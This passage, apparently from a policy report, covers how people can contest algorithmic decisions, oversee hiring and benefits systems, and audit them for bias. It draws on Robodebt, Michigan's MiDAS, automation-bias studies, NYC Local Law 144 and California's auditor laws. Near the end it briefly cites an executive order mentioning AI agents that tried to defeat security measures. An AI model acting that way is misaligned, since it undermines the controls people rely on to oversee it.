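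Organisations that apply rules written by people also need both kinds of challenge, but challenging the rule itself matters more when a machine wrote it, because perhaps nobody ever considered whether it was justified. A reviewer who looks at cases one at a time could grant exceptions for years without asking whether the rule should exist.

An affected person should be able to challenge the rule, but she rarely has the evidence to do it alone. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (Pi, Lichner and colleagues, 2026) studied 43 public disputes over AI and found four kinds of challenger: affected individuals, public-interest groups, workers' and professional bodies, and regulators. Groups could combine cases and act where a harm was too spread out for any one person to prove. Staff should also be able to raise a challenge. At St George's, two senior lecturers reported the admissions program.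 The firm's own reviewer should have a duty to challenge a rule when several appeals point to it.

### Robodebt

In Australia, people won individual appeals for years against a rule that stayed in force. The Department of Human Services developed a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to recover benefit overpayments going back to 2010–11, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). The scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which spread a person's yearly income from tax records evenly across the fortnights of the year.

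Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of the tax year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the remaining 13 fortnights, truthfully reporting no income. Averaging her earnings over all 26 fortnights gives A$1,000 for each, so she appears to have concealed A$13,000. Peter Whiteford, who wrote a report for the public inquiry, explained in The Conversation that the method assumed stable earnings over a whole year, which was unlikely for students and people with irregular work.

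Until Robodebt, compliance officers examined the file and asked employers for information before deciding that a debt existed. Under Robodebt, recipients had to produce details that contradicted the department's figure, or the department would raise a debt and could add a 10% penalty, according to Self-Employed Australia. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* states that some people couldn't reply because of disability, disadvantage or distress, and that many tribunal decisions struck down income averaging while the scheme continued.

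The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, reported that the scheme had drawn heavy public criticism by the end of 2016. The government still kept raising debts solely from averaged income until November 2019. The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful late that year, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*.

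The government had raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people, according to Mortgage Business. The New Daily (2023) reports that the government wrongfully recovered over A$750 million from 381,000 of them. The inquiry linked the scheme to at least three suicides.

In 2020 the government settled a class action and reduced every debt based on averaging to zero. It agreed to return more than A$720 million and pay A$112 million in compensation, then agreed to pay a further A$475 million after the inquiry uncovered new evidence (TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims of the illegal welfare debt*). In June 2026 a court approved the second settlement, which took the total cost above A$2.4 billion (SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved*, 2026). About 125,000 people are due to receive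 the new compensation, and the government plans to exempt it from tax (AAP's *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*).

### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency also put the burden of proof on claimants. In October 2013 it introduced the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which compared claimants' reports with employers' records. MiDAS sometimes spread a quarter's wages evenly over its weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's income. When the figures didn't match, the system sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account she no longer used. If she didn't reply within ten days, it could find her guilty of fraud without any staff reviewing the case. The agency could then demand the money back with interest and a penalty of up to four times the amount.

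Claimants' lawyers helped expose the problem, and a group of claimants sued in federal court in 2015. The agency stopped making fully automated fraud findings that year. It later reviewed about 40,000 such findings and concluded that roughly 85% were wrong. Of about 23,000 findings in which staff played some part, 44% were wrong, so involving a person was not enough to protect claimants.

The agency refunded about $21 million. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages for violations of their right to due process, and the state then agreed to pay another $20 million to settle a class action.

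Officials and contractors, not learning algorithms, decided to average income and to treat silence as an admission. The two cases therefore provide no evidence that machine-designed rules are worse than rules written by people. They show how long a bad rule can last when people must disprove the system's conclusion and a successful appeal corrects only one case. A fault in a rule written by an agent could take even longer to find, because there may be no policy document that states the rule.

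### How organisations resist challenges

Pi and colleagues sorted the ways organisations responded to challenges into six groups. An appeal procedure can anticipate each of them:

| Response | Example from the study | What the procedure should require |
|---|---|---|
| Deny responsibility | Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity | One named party that must answer, whoever supplied the system |
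| Deny or play down harm | Arkansas officials stressed that some people's home-care hours had risen, though nearly half had suffered substantial cuts | Regular publication of appeals, reversals and the number of people affected |
| Restrict challenges | Arkansas argued that claimants had to exhaust its internal procedures before going to court | A date after which the person can go to an outside body |
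| Defend the system | The UK prime minister called the 2020 exam-grading algorithm "robust" | A decision on the person's own evidence, whatever the system's average accuracy |
| Keep the system secret | Idaho called its formula for care budgets a trade secret | Full access for the reviewer |
| Make small concessions or delay | Arkansas adjusted individual cases but resisted changing the algorithm | A deadline for correcting everyone affected |

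In the Idaho case, the claimants stopped disputing the formula and argued instead that the state had given them no meaningful chance to contest the cuts. In 2017 they won a court-ordered replacement, but the state still hadn't fully introduced it by 2026. Disputes ended much faster when the harm was obvious, one institution was clearly responsible, and it had an alternative that was easy to adopt. The UK government, for example, dropped its grading algorithm within the year and used teachers' assessments instead.

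Pi and colleagues relied on public sources, so their cases overrepresent disputes that reached the news or the courts. An organisation that corrected a mistake after one phone call would probably not appear. The table is therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often organisations behave this way. An organisation that defends its system may also be right, which is one reason to have an independent reviewer.

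### A workable appeal procedure

The time limits below are suggestions, and an organisation would have to adjust them to its own decisions and the law that applies to it.

1. The person has 30 days to object, starting when she actually receives the reasons and the data used. The organisation accepts late objections if she had a good reason for missing the deadline.
2. The organisation has to support its decision with evidence. An unexplained mismatch between two databases is a reason to ask a question, and her silence doesn't prove the answer.
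3. The decision has no further effect while she waits. A benefits agency keeps paying her and doesn't collect the disputed debt. An employer keeps an interview slot free, and a lender holds the terms it advertised when she applied.
4. The reviewer had no part in designing the system or making the decision. He can see the procedure and the data, take new evidence, and reverse the result without asking permission from the department that made it.
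5. The reviewer replies in writing within 14 days for a job and 30 days for a benefit. If he misses the deadline, a benefits claimant wins, and a job applicant gets the interview.
6. She can take a refusal to an ombudsman, regulator or court.

Under the third rule, an agency will pay some people who turn out not to be entitled to the money. It can recover some, but not all, of that money after a fair hearing. A claimant who loses her income for three months may lose her home, and she won't get it back by winning her appeal. In Michigan, where most of the automated findings were wrong, withholding money until people had disproved the accusation would have harmed far more honest claimants than dishonest ones.

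Reviewing objections may take an employer less time than it fears. If 10% of the 810 people rejected for Job 1 object and each review takes 20 minutes, the reviewer needs 27 hours. Many objections will concern a wrong date or a missing qualification, which takes less time to check than a disagreement about someone's ability.

### Finding everyone affected by the same fault

When an appeal succeeds, the reviewer should write down what caused the mistake and ask the analyst who else it could have affected. For the misread date, the analyst searches the stored applications for résumés with the same layout. For an unjustified deduction, she reruns every application that the faulty function handled, using the stored version that made each decision with the deduction removed.

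The firm should then contact everyone whose result changes, without waiting for them to complain. Many won't know they have grounds for a complaint, and as Robodebt showed, those who most need a correction may be the least able to ask for one. If the job is still open, they get an interview. If it has been filled, the firm can offer them an interview for the next similar job or pay compensation. An agency repays the money with interest and removes any finding of fraud from the person's record.

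Some corrections would also turn an acceptance into a rejection. Removing a deduction can do this if the firm interviews the top 40 candidates, because those who move up displace others, but not if the cut-off is fixed at 60 points. The firm should let candidates keep interviews it has already offered, since they did nothing wrong, and add places for those it wrongly rejected.

If a vendor supplied the function, other employers may have used it too. The firm should report the fault to the vendor, and its contract should require the vendor to tell those employers and rerun the applications they received. Otherwise an applicant may win her appeal at one firm while rejections caused by the same fault still stand at others.

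## Choosing where people oversee the system

An appeal begins only when someone objects, and by then a rejected job applicant may already have missed her interview. A firm can also have people check the system before its results take effect. They can review every decision, review only flagged or randomly chosen ones, or approve the rule before the system applies it to anyone.

The two-job example has 3,000 applications, and the function rejects 1,520 of them. With some assumptions about how long each review takes, the work looks like this:

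| What people review | Work | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Every application | 3,000 at three minutes each | 150 |
| Every rejection | 1,520 at three minutes each | 76 |
| 300 flagged applications and a random 150 | 450 at ten minutes each | 75 |
| The rule, before use | Three people for eight hours each | 24, and again whenever the rule changes |

Reviewing every application would take one recruiter about four weeks. A firm that can't spare that time may limit her to one minute per application. This cuts the total to 50 hours, but leaves her little time to do more than look at the score and agree.

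A recruiter who reads an application can notice facts that the function doesn't use, such as a recent work placement. But she sees one person at a time, and if six recruiters share the work, they may all miss that the deduction for time out of work repeatedly keeps group B applicants from getting interviews. Someone who reviews the rule can remove the deduction for every applicant with one change, but won't know about any applicant's work placement.

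Reviewing only some cases costs less, but the firm has to select the right ones. It could flag scores close to the cut-off and applications with missing data. HIIG, a research institute in Berlin, argues from a study of lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. However, an applicant who loses 30 points because of a misread date may fall so far below the cut-off that her case doesn't look ambiguous.

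The random sample is meant to find such errors. If a fault affects 30 of the 3,000 applications, a random sample of 150 has about a 79% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.95³⁰). If it affects only three, the chance is 14%. The reviewer also has to recognise the fault.

### What people do with a biased recommendation

Case review protects applicants only if reviewers disagree with the system when it is wrong. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 528 people and simulated AI recommendations. Participants chose candidates for 16 occupations, half high-status, such as nurse practitioner, and half low-status, such as housekeeper.

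In each scenario, a participant had four minutes to read five résumés and pick three people to interview. Two candidates were white, and two were both Black, both Asian or both Hispanic. Their names and membership of student and cultural groups signalled their race. All four had similar qualifications, which the researchers had checked by asking 40 other people to rate the work histories. The fifth was unqualified, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two candidates of one race and one of the other.

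Participants first chose without AI. They then saw three sets of recommendations in random order: one neutral, one moderately biased and one severely biased. For the moderate bias, the researchers measured how strongly three real language models favoured white candidates, then used that rate or reversed it. The severely biased recommendations included candidates of only one race. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant chose two white candidates and one other, not the reverse:

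| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favour white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Moderately favour the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Only white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Only the other group | 9% | 14% |

Participants showed no significant racial preference without AI or with neutral recommendations. When the AI was moderately biased, their choices matched its recommendations so closely that any difference could be due to chance. They followed severely biased recommendations slightly less often, but still about 85% to 90% of the time. They followed the AI about as readily when it was biased against white candidates as when it favoured them, so it wasn't just giving them an excuse to act on a prejudice they already had.

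A low opinion of the AI didn't protect participants from its influence. Those who rated its recommendations as poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to favour white candidates for a high-status job when the AI recommended only the other group. People who considered the recommendations unimportant shifted by only 4 points on average when severe bias matched common American stereotypes about race and status, but by 49 points when it went against them. Reviewers may therefore be better at catching bias they expect.

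Some participants took an implicit association test before choosing candidates. The test measures how quickly someone sorts words and pictures into pairs of categories, here race and social status, to detect associations they may not be aware of. Taking it first seemed to make choices less stereotypical. For high-status jobs, for example, preference for Black and Hispanic candidates rose by about 13%. The overall pattern was statistically significant, but none of the individual comparisons was, so the evidence is too weak for an employer to rely on the test as a safeguard. Participants' scores also didn't predict their choices.

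The participants came from Prolific, an online research panel, and the paper doesn't show that they were professional recruiters. When asked about their hiring experience, they most often answered "a small amount". Experience made no detectable difference to the results, though Wilson and colleagues call for studies of experienced recruiters.

Participants could also follow the AI without choosing a worse candidate, because the four qualified candidates were about equally good. The experiment therefore shows that recommendations can influence which of several similar candidates people choose, but not that people would accept a bad candidate because an AI recommended him. The researchers excluded the 15% of original trials in which participants chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Four minutes may not have been long enough to read carefully.

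### Whether professionals do better

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, ran a similar test for the European Commission with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each participant chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. The applicants were real people who had earlier done a summing task or played a lending game, and participants earned more if they picked someone who had done well.

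A third of the participants decided alone. Another third had advice from a "generic" model that strongly favoured men and, less strongly, Germans. The rest had advice from a "fair" model that didn't use sex or nationality. The researchers told participants which kind of model they had, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. The professionals were as likely to follow the generic model as the fair one.

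The fair model reduced bias based on sex but not bias based on nationality. Germans tended to prefer German applicants, and Italians tended to prefer Italians. Participants overrode fair advice to suit these preferences, so letting people overrule a system can add bias as well as correct it.

An earlier account of the project by the EU Policy Lab (2024) reports that participants largely ignored the AI's advice, whereas people in the experiment by Wilson and colleagues followed it closely. The earlier account is compatible with the later finding, because people can follow two models equally often while following neither very much. But nobody can assume a fixed rate of deference, so an employer has to measure how often its own reviewers overrule the system and whether they are right when they do.

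Researchers also interviewed 13 of the professionals. When the professionals' own view of fairness conflicted with their company's interests, they put the company first. They wanted clearer guidance on when to override a recommendation. For example, an employer could tell reviewers to disregard any deduction for an employment gap spent caring for someone.

### Recruiters and a recommender at Jobindex

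Evidence from real recruiting is more encouraging. Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, studied 58,765 vacancies handled by recruiters at Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal. For each vacancy, a model recommended 100 people from a database of more than 180,000 CVs. The recruiter could look at this list before searching the database, or search without it. The screen hid candidates' names, photos and sex.

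To measure gender balance, they divided the rate at which available women were chosen by the rate for men.

| Who chose the candidates | Women's rate divided by men's |
|---|---|
| Recruiters who skipped the list | 0.81 |
| The model alone | 0.70 |
| Recruiters who checked the list and then searched | 0.85 |

The figure for the model alone assumes that Jobindex contacted its top recommendations automatically. When recruiters used the list, the ratio was 0.79 for the people they picked from it and 0.88 for those they found by searching afterwards. The balance also improved as recruiters looked more closely. Among recruiters who skipped the list, the ratio was 0.69 for the CVs that appeared on their screens and 0.81 for the people they contacted.

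On this measure, recruiters and the model did better together than either did alone. But the recruiters chose when to use the list, often based on how difficult the vacancy seemed and its industry. The ratio also counts everyone with an available CV, qualified or not. If recruiters skipped the list more often for electricians' jobs, where most candidates are men, that alone could lower the ratio for searches without the list.

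Kaya and Bogers also make an error in reporting their main result. They give the difference between recruiters with and without the list as 0.063, but their averages differ by 0.041. Kaya works for Jobindex, which doesn't know which candidates were hired. The study is therefore good evidence that experienced recruiters can improve on a model's list, but weak evidence that the list improved the recruiters' own searches.

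The recruiters at Jobindex could look for people the model had missed, which participants in the résumé experiment could not do. If an employer shows recruiters only the applications its function advances, even a very careful recruiter can't find the people it missed.

### Green's objection to human oversight

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Ben Green (2021) examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents from around the world. He uses "human oversight" to mean a person's judgement when an algorithm produces a particular prediction or decision. He argues that most research finds people unable to do what these policies expect.

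The policies may then do harm as well as fail to help. A government can adopt a faulty algorithm because a person will have the final say, which reassures people but doesn't fix the fault. When something goes wrong, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who approved the decision, even if that official had only three minutes to review it and no way to examine the algorithm.

Green proposes that before using an algorithm, a government agency explain in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that the proposed human oversight works. The agency would publish the explanation and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval. Green doesn't want governments to abandon human oversight or stop using algorithms altogether, but adding a human reviewer would not make an algorithm acceptable if it violated fundamental rights or was untrustworthy.

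One reply is that imperfect review may still prevent some harm. Michigan's fraud findings, for example, were wrong roughly half as often when staff took part. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the comparison doesn't prove that their involvement reduced errors. Green could also argue that nobody should use a process that still wrongly accuses so many people, even if staff take part.

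Unusual cases are another reason to keep people involved. Wilson and colleagues don't recommend removing people from hiring decisions, because people are flexible and can take responsibility. Green himself recognises that officials need discretion to respond to individual circumstances, which fixed rules can't anticipate. These reasons better support having someone who can hear an applicant's explanation and investigate it than having someone confirm hundreds of scores.

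Green seems right that whoever relies on human oversight should have to show that it works. An employer can test this by adding applications with known errors to the reviewers' normal workload. If reviewers catch 10 out of 40, three-quarters of such errors would probably get through. The employer should run the test before launch and during use, and make sure that no real applicant loses an interview because of it.

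### What the law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Gaudeul and colleagues explain that this is meant to prevent and minimise risks to fundamental rights. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's output. The warning given to the professionals in the Commission's experiment suggests that awareness alone won't be enough.

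Article 14 doesn't generally require someone to review every decision, so employers still have to choose where to place their reviewers. For hiring systems, the article's oversight duty is among those postponed to 2 December 2027.

California adopted a more specific rule on 30 September 2026 for dismissing and disciplining employees. It takes effect on 1 July 2027 and doesn't cover hiring. GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) forbids an employer to rely solely on an automated decision system for these decisions. If the employer relies primarily on one, a person must corroborate the result, and the employer can't use it if that person fails to corroborate it or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. The employer must give the employee a written notice that names a human contact, and the employee can ask for a description of her own data that the system used.

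Under the law, once someone shows that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. The labor commissioner, the attorney general and local prosecutors can enforce the law, according to the California State Senate. The civil penalty is $500 per violation.

The law's weakness is that it lets a reviewer corroborate a result with the same data that produced it, though the reviewer may also use manager evaluations or witness interviews. If a warehouse scanner missed half of an employee's work, a reviewer who checks the system's productivity score against the scanner records will find that they agree. The employer should therefore require at least one independent source, even though the law doesn't.

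### Giving reasons for a rule nobody can read

Someone still has to examine the rule itself. Katherine Strandburg's *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automated Decision Tools* divides the work of deciding many cases among agenda setters, who choose the goals; rulemakers, who turn them into criteria; and adjudicators, who apply the criteria to each case. In the two-job firm, the head of recruitment sets the goals, the analyst uses the agent to make the rule, and recruiters apply the function's results.

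These people owe applicants explanations, and they also need them from each other. The head of recruitment can't tell whether the rule serves her goals unless the analyst explains it, and a recruiter can't tell when to depart from the rule unless she knows its purpose. A model too complex to read makes all of these explanations harder to give.

Strandburg compares designing such a model to rulemaking by US government agencies, which generally have to give reasons for their rules. She argues that even when people can't explain how a tool combines the facts, they can still explain a great deal about how they designed it, how it performs and how they use it. That information can serve many of the purposes of a traditional explanation.

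Suppose the firm's model has 5,000 weights. Nobody can say what each one means, but the firm can explain why it counts two years' service as success, why it trained the model on records from one depot, which facts it excluded and how it set the cut-off. If the firm used one depot's records only because they were easiest to get, a reviewer can reject the model without understanding any of the weights.

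Strandburg acknowledges that these reasons leave some questions unanswered. It is harder to judge whether an unreadable model will work for unusual people or new situations, and harder for data scientists to work with people who know the job. A recruiter may know that good drivers often return after years in the army, but she can't tell from a table of weights whether the model treats them fairly. She can, however, write 20 unusual applications and say what should happen to each, and a data scientist can then run the model on them.

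The reviewer can also ask for a rule that people can read. An agent can easily produce both a complex model and a short points table. If the table is almost as accurate on held-back applications, the firm needs a good reason to choose the complex model.

### Approving a rule that an agent proposes

Suppose the agent proposes deducting a point for each month since an applicant's last job ended. Before deciding, the reviewer should receive:

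- a description of the change that an applicant could understand
- evidence that the deduction relates to performance in the job, checked by a person and not taken from the agent's comments
- the results of the old and new rules on the same past applications, for each job and group
- a list of the applications whose result would change, so that recruiters can read some of them
- the results for the unusual applications that recruiters wrote.

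If the deduction accounts for the whole gap in Job 1, the comparison shows group B's impact ratio falling from 1.00 to 0.76 before the rule affects anyone. The reviewer might still approve the deduction given strong evidence that it predicts poor performance and that no less harmful rule would work as well. If the only evidence is that it raised the agent's accuracy score, she should refuse it, because the score may reward agreement with supervisors who disliked career gaps.

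The reviewer should put her name and reasons on the decision, and she should not be the analyst who ran the agent. Her approval covers only the version she reviewed, so any later revision needs a new approval. Because an agent could propose changes every day, the firm should collect them and consider them between recruitment rounds, so that everyone who applies for the same job faces the same rule.

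Reviewers might defer to an agent's proposal, as participants in the résumé experiment deferred to recommendations. But the experiments by Wilson and Gaudeul and their colleagues tested people choosing between candidates, not people approving rules, so Green's demand for evidence applies here too. The firm could occasionally submit a rule it knows is faulty and see whether the reviewer rejects it.

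### Giving affected people a part in the decision

Future applicants can't comment on a rule because nobody yet knows who they are. The firm can instead consult a panel of past applicants, including some it rejected, along with staff representatives and groups that represent disabled people or carers. It should pay panel members for their time. Outside organisations should choose at least some of the members, since a firm that picks the whole panel can pick people who will agree with it.

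The panel needs the proposal in plain language at least two weeks before the decision. If nobody can read the model, the panel should get the goals, data, labels and test results. Someone who has cared for a parent may quickly see a problem that an analyst would miss in the deduction for time out of work.

Consultation alone isn't accountability, so the firm should answer each objection in writing before it uses the rule. A panel that is not satisfied should be able to send the proposal to an independent reviewer who can block it. Strandburg notes that the public has a role in setting goals even for private decisions about employment and credit, though some employers will consider this process an intrusion into a business decision. A benefits agency has less room to object because it exercises public authority.

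### Dividing the reviewers' time

The two-job firm could spend 24 hours reviewing the rule and 75 hours on the flagged and random applications. If 10% of the people it rejects appeal and each appeal takes 20 minutes, appeals will add about 51 hours. The total is about 150 hours, the same as spending three minutes on every application.

For this firm, dividing the time seems better than reviewing every application briefly. The rule gets a proper examination, and reviewers have at least ten minutes for each case they read. But applicants outside the selection will get no individual review unless they appeal, so the firm has to tell them how.

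A benefits agency should have someone investigate every proposed refusal before it takes effect, because an appeal may come too late to help the claimant. That person should have the authority to approve the payment and enough time to contact the claimant. If the agency can't afford this, it should automate only approvals.

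## Auditing the results independently

The people who approve a rule and review individual cases usually work for the organisation that wants to use the rule. In an independent audit, an outsider measures how the system's decisions turned out. In hiring, this is usually a bias audit, which compares how often the system selects people from different groups.

### A bias audit of the two-job example

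The auditor starts with one job. Let a and b be the selection rates of groups A and B, and let m and n be the numbers of people who applied from each. When group A has the higher rate,

impact ratio of group B = b / a.

For Job 1, a is 500 / 1,000 = 50% and b is 190 / 500 = 38%, so the impact ratio is 0.76.

Chance can also produce a gap, especially when few people apply. To judge whether it did, the auditor supposes that the function selects both groups at one underlying rate, p. She estimates p by dividing everyone selected by everyone who applied, then calculates

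z = (a − b) / √(p(1 − p)(1/m + 1/n)).

The denominator is the size of gap that chance typically produces. For Job 1, p is 690 / 1,500 = 0.46 and the typical gap is 0.027, so z is 0.12 / 0.027, or about 4.4. By convention, a gap is statistically significant if z is above 1.96 or below −1.96, because chance alone produces a z outside that range only 5% of the time. Chance would produce a z as extreme as 4.4 in about one in 100,000 audits.

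| What the auditor examines | Group A's rate | Group B's rate | Lower impact ratio | Size of z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job 1 | 50% | 38% | 0.76 (group B) | 4.4 |
| Job 2 | 50% | 58% | 0.86 (group A) | 2.9 |
| Both jobs pooled | 50% | 48% | 0.96 (group B) | 1.0 |
| Job 1 with 100 and 50 applicants | 50% | 38% | 0.76 (group B) | 1.4 |

Pooling the jobs hides the disparity, as it did at pymetrics. With z at only 1.0, the auditor finds nothing to report.

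The last row has the same rates as Job 1 but a tenth of the applicants, and the test no longer detects the problem. This doesn't show that the problem is absent, because if the function's true rates were 50% and 38%, an audit of this size would find a significant gap only about three times in ten. The auditor can combine several recruitment rounds for the same job, rather than different jobs, as long as the firm used the same version of the function in each round. Two rounds with the same rates would bring z to 1.97, just over the limit.

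In very large audits, by contrast, even a small gap can produce a high z. With groups of 100,000 and 50,000 applicants, selection rates of 50% and 49% give a z of about 3.7, although the impact ratio is 0.98. An audit should report both figures, because the ratio measures the size of the gap and z measures how hard the gap is to explain by chance.

### What an impact ratio leaves out

The impact ratio does not measure whether the criterion is valid, meaning whether people who score well do the job well. A function that picked applicants by lottery would have a ratio close to 1 but would be useless for finding good drivers.

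The ratio also doesn't show whether the function treats individuals consistently. Suppose a program misreads the dates on one résumé in twenty because of the layout, and that layout is equally common in both groups. The errors would leave the ratio almost unchanged, but each applicant whose dates were misread would still have a valid complaint.

The ratio also covers only people who applied. Suppose a town has 400 qualified drivers in each group, and the advertisement says recent experience is essential. All 400 from group A apply, but only 100 from group B do. If the function selects half of each group's applicants, the impact ratio is a perfect 1.00, even though 200 drivers from group A get an interview and only 50 from group B do.

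A ratio below 0.8 doesn't prove unlawful discrimination. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission calls the threshold "merely a rule of thumb", as Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) point out in *Auditing the Audits*.

### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using an automated employment decision tool unless an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. The city passed the law in 2021, and the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection says it began enforcing it on 5 July 2023. Employers must publish a summary of the audit on their websites and notify candidates that they use the tool. The notice must name the characteristics that the tool assesses and tell candidates that they can request an alternative process or a reasonable accommodation, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law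 signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

The summary must give selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by the two combined. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.5 and keep using the tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) prefers the term "disparate impact audit", because the law requires auditors to measure only one kind of bias and only for race and gender. The requirements omit age and disability, so an audit could meet all of them without testing for the kind of age bias alleged in the Workday case.

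For tools that produce a score, auditors compare the share of each group that scores above the median, but few employers interview the top half of their applicants. Suppose half of group A's 1,000 applicants and half of group B's 500 score above the median, but the firm interviews only the top 150, of whom 120 come from group A and 30 from group B. The published ratio is 1.00, even though the firm interviews 6% of group B and 12% of group A, a ratio of 0.5.

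Gerchick and colleagues searched for every audit published from July 2023 to early November 2024. The city kept no public collection, so six researchers spent hundreds of hours looking through careers pages, privacy policies and auditors' websites. They found 44 reports, which contained 116 audits and covered about 2% of the Fortune 500. More than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report, though the law doesn't cover all such software.

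Many of the audits would be of little use to an applicant:

- In 53% of them, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. None of these low ratios came from comparing the sexes alone.
- In 62%, the researchers couldn't identify the job for which the employer used the tool.
- The law lets an auditor pool data from several employers. Reports that JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington posted about HireVue tools appeared to share some results, and a reader often couldn't tell how much of the data came from the employer that published the audit.
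- The law allows invented test data when real data are too scarce. About one report in six used test data, and in at least one case a random number generator had supplied the scores.
- Some employers posted each new audit at the same web address and so erased the old one.

Missing data are probably the most serious weakness. In 83% of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out. To see how much this could matter, Gerchick and colleagues calculated the range of possible rates for each group. If the auditor knows of n applicants from a group, of whom s were selected, and x applicants are of unknown group, the group's true rate lies between

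s / (n + x) and (s + x) / (n + x).

The lower limit is what the group's rate would be if all the applicants whose group is unknown belonged to it and the tool rejected them all. In Job 2, group A's ratio of 0.86 looks acceptable. If 100 more people applied without stating their group, the lower limit for group A's rate is 500 / 1,100, or 45%, and the ratio could be as low as 0.78.

On this calculation, 70% of the ratios in the published audits could have been below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that the assumption is extreme. When they instead assumed that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the known ones, the figure fell to 28%. Even so, a published ratio of 0.85 provides little reassurance if it leaves out half the applicants.

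### Enforcement and the Comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review that called the city's enforcement of the law between July 2023 and June 2025 "ineffective". DLA Piper reports that the Comptroller criticised the handling of complaints and found the city's compliance checks inaccurate. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, reports that the department also did little to look for violations itself.

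The department agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations, and Timko and Schmidt advise employers to expect stricter enforcement. That would probably bring business to their firm, DCI Consulting, which produced a fifth of the reports in the study by Gerchick and colleagues. It would also put more audits on employers' websites, but it wouldn't change what the law requires auditors to calculate.

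### Who decides that an audit is necessary, and who pays

A tool falls under Local Law 144 only if it uses techniques such as machine learning or data analytics and "substantially" assists or replaces human judgement in screening. The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tool Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023) lists these criteria, but in practice each employer decides whether its own tool meets them. An employer whose recruiters look at every score can conclude that the tool doesn't substantially assist them and therefore publish nothing.

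An outsider who finds no audit on a company's website can't tell whether the company is breaking the law, has decided the law doesn't apply, or uses no such tool. This is the "null compliance" in the 2024 paper's title. One remedy would be to make employers file their reasons with the regulator when they decide a screening tool is exempt, so that the regulator could inspect a sample of the exemptions. A firm whose agent wrote a simple points table should have to file too, since the firm might argue that adding up points isn't machine learning.

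Employers and vendors choose their auditor and usually pay for the work, so an auditor who reports bad results may lose the next contract. Researchers cited by Gerchick and colleagues warn of "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor selects the data or the model that gives the best-looking result. Gerchick and colleagues found that one auditor stated whether each tool had "passed", even where race or sex was missing for the vast majority of applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

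That record doesn't prove the auditor is biased, because a client that received a bad result could drop the tool and would then have nothing to publish. But outsiders can't tell a lenient auditor from a strict one whose clients keep failed audits private. If employers paid a fee to the regulator and the regulator assigned the auditor, clients could no longer shop for a favourable one. Requiring auditors to register every audit before they begin would expose the results that clients prefer not to publish.

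### California's auditor registry

California has begun to regulate AI auditors through two laws that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026. From 1 January 2029, one requires anyone who sells or conducts a "covered AI audit" in the state to register, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Its sponsor said, "We cannot expect industry to simply grade its own homework," as CBS News reported in *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. The other law, SB 813, creates a voluntary higher tier of auditors with state credentials.

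A registered auditor can't take on an audit if a financial or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. It can't evaluate its own earlier work, or assign anyone to the audit who had material responsibility for its subject at the client within the previous 12 months. Its report must describe the audit's limitations and the remedies for any faults, and it must keep its records for at least ten years. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* sets out these rules and notes that neither of the laws it describes requires a company to have an audit. The client can still choose and pay the auditor.

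It is unclear which audits of hiring tools the registry will cover. It applies to audits that assess the internal controls a company needs for an AI system to comply with state law. An audit meant to show that a hiring tool meets California's rules on automated decisions could qualify, but one done only for New York's law probably wouldn't. The state is more immediately concerned with other risks. State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) lists attempts to create bioweapons with AI and agents that tried to defeat security measures among the reasons for speeding up the laws. The order, signed on 18 September, requires key work on the registry by 1 December 2027, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026).

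### What the auditor can see

Even an independent auditor can find only what her access allows. Suppose again that an agent added a deduction for the time since an applicant's last job ended, and that this caused the disparity in Job 1.

| What the auditor receives | What she can find |
|---|---|
| Records of applicants and results | Group B's impact ratio is 0.76, but the cause is unknown |
| Permission to run new cases | Lengthening the gap since the last job lowers the score |
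| Data and code | The deduction itself, and the past ratings that may have taught it to the agent |
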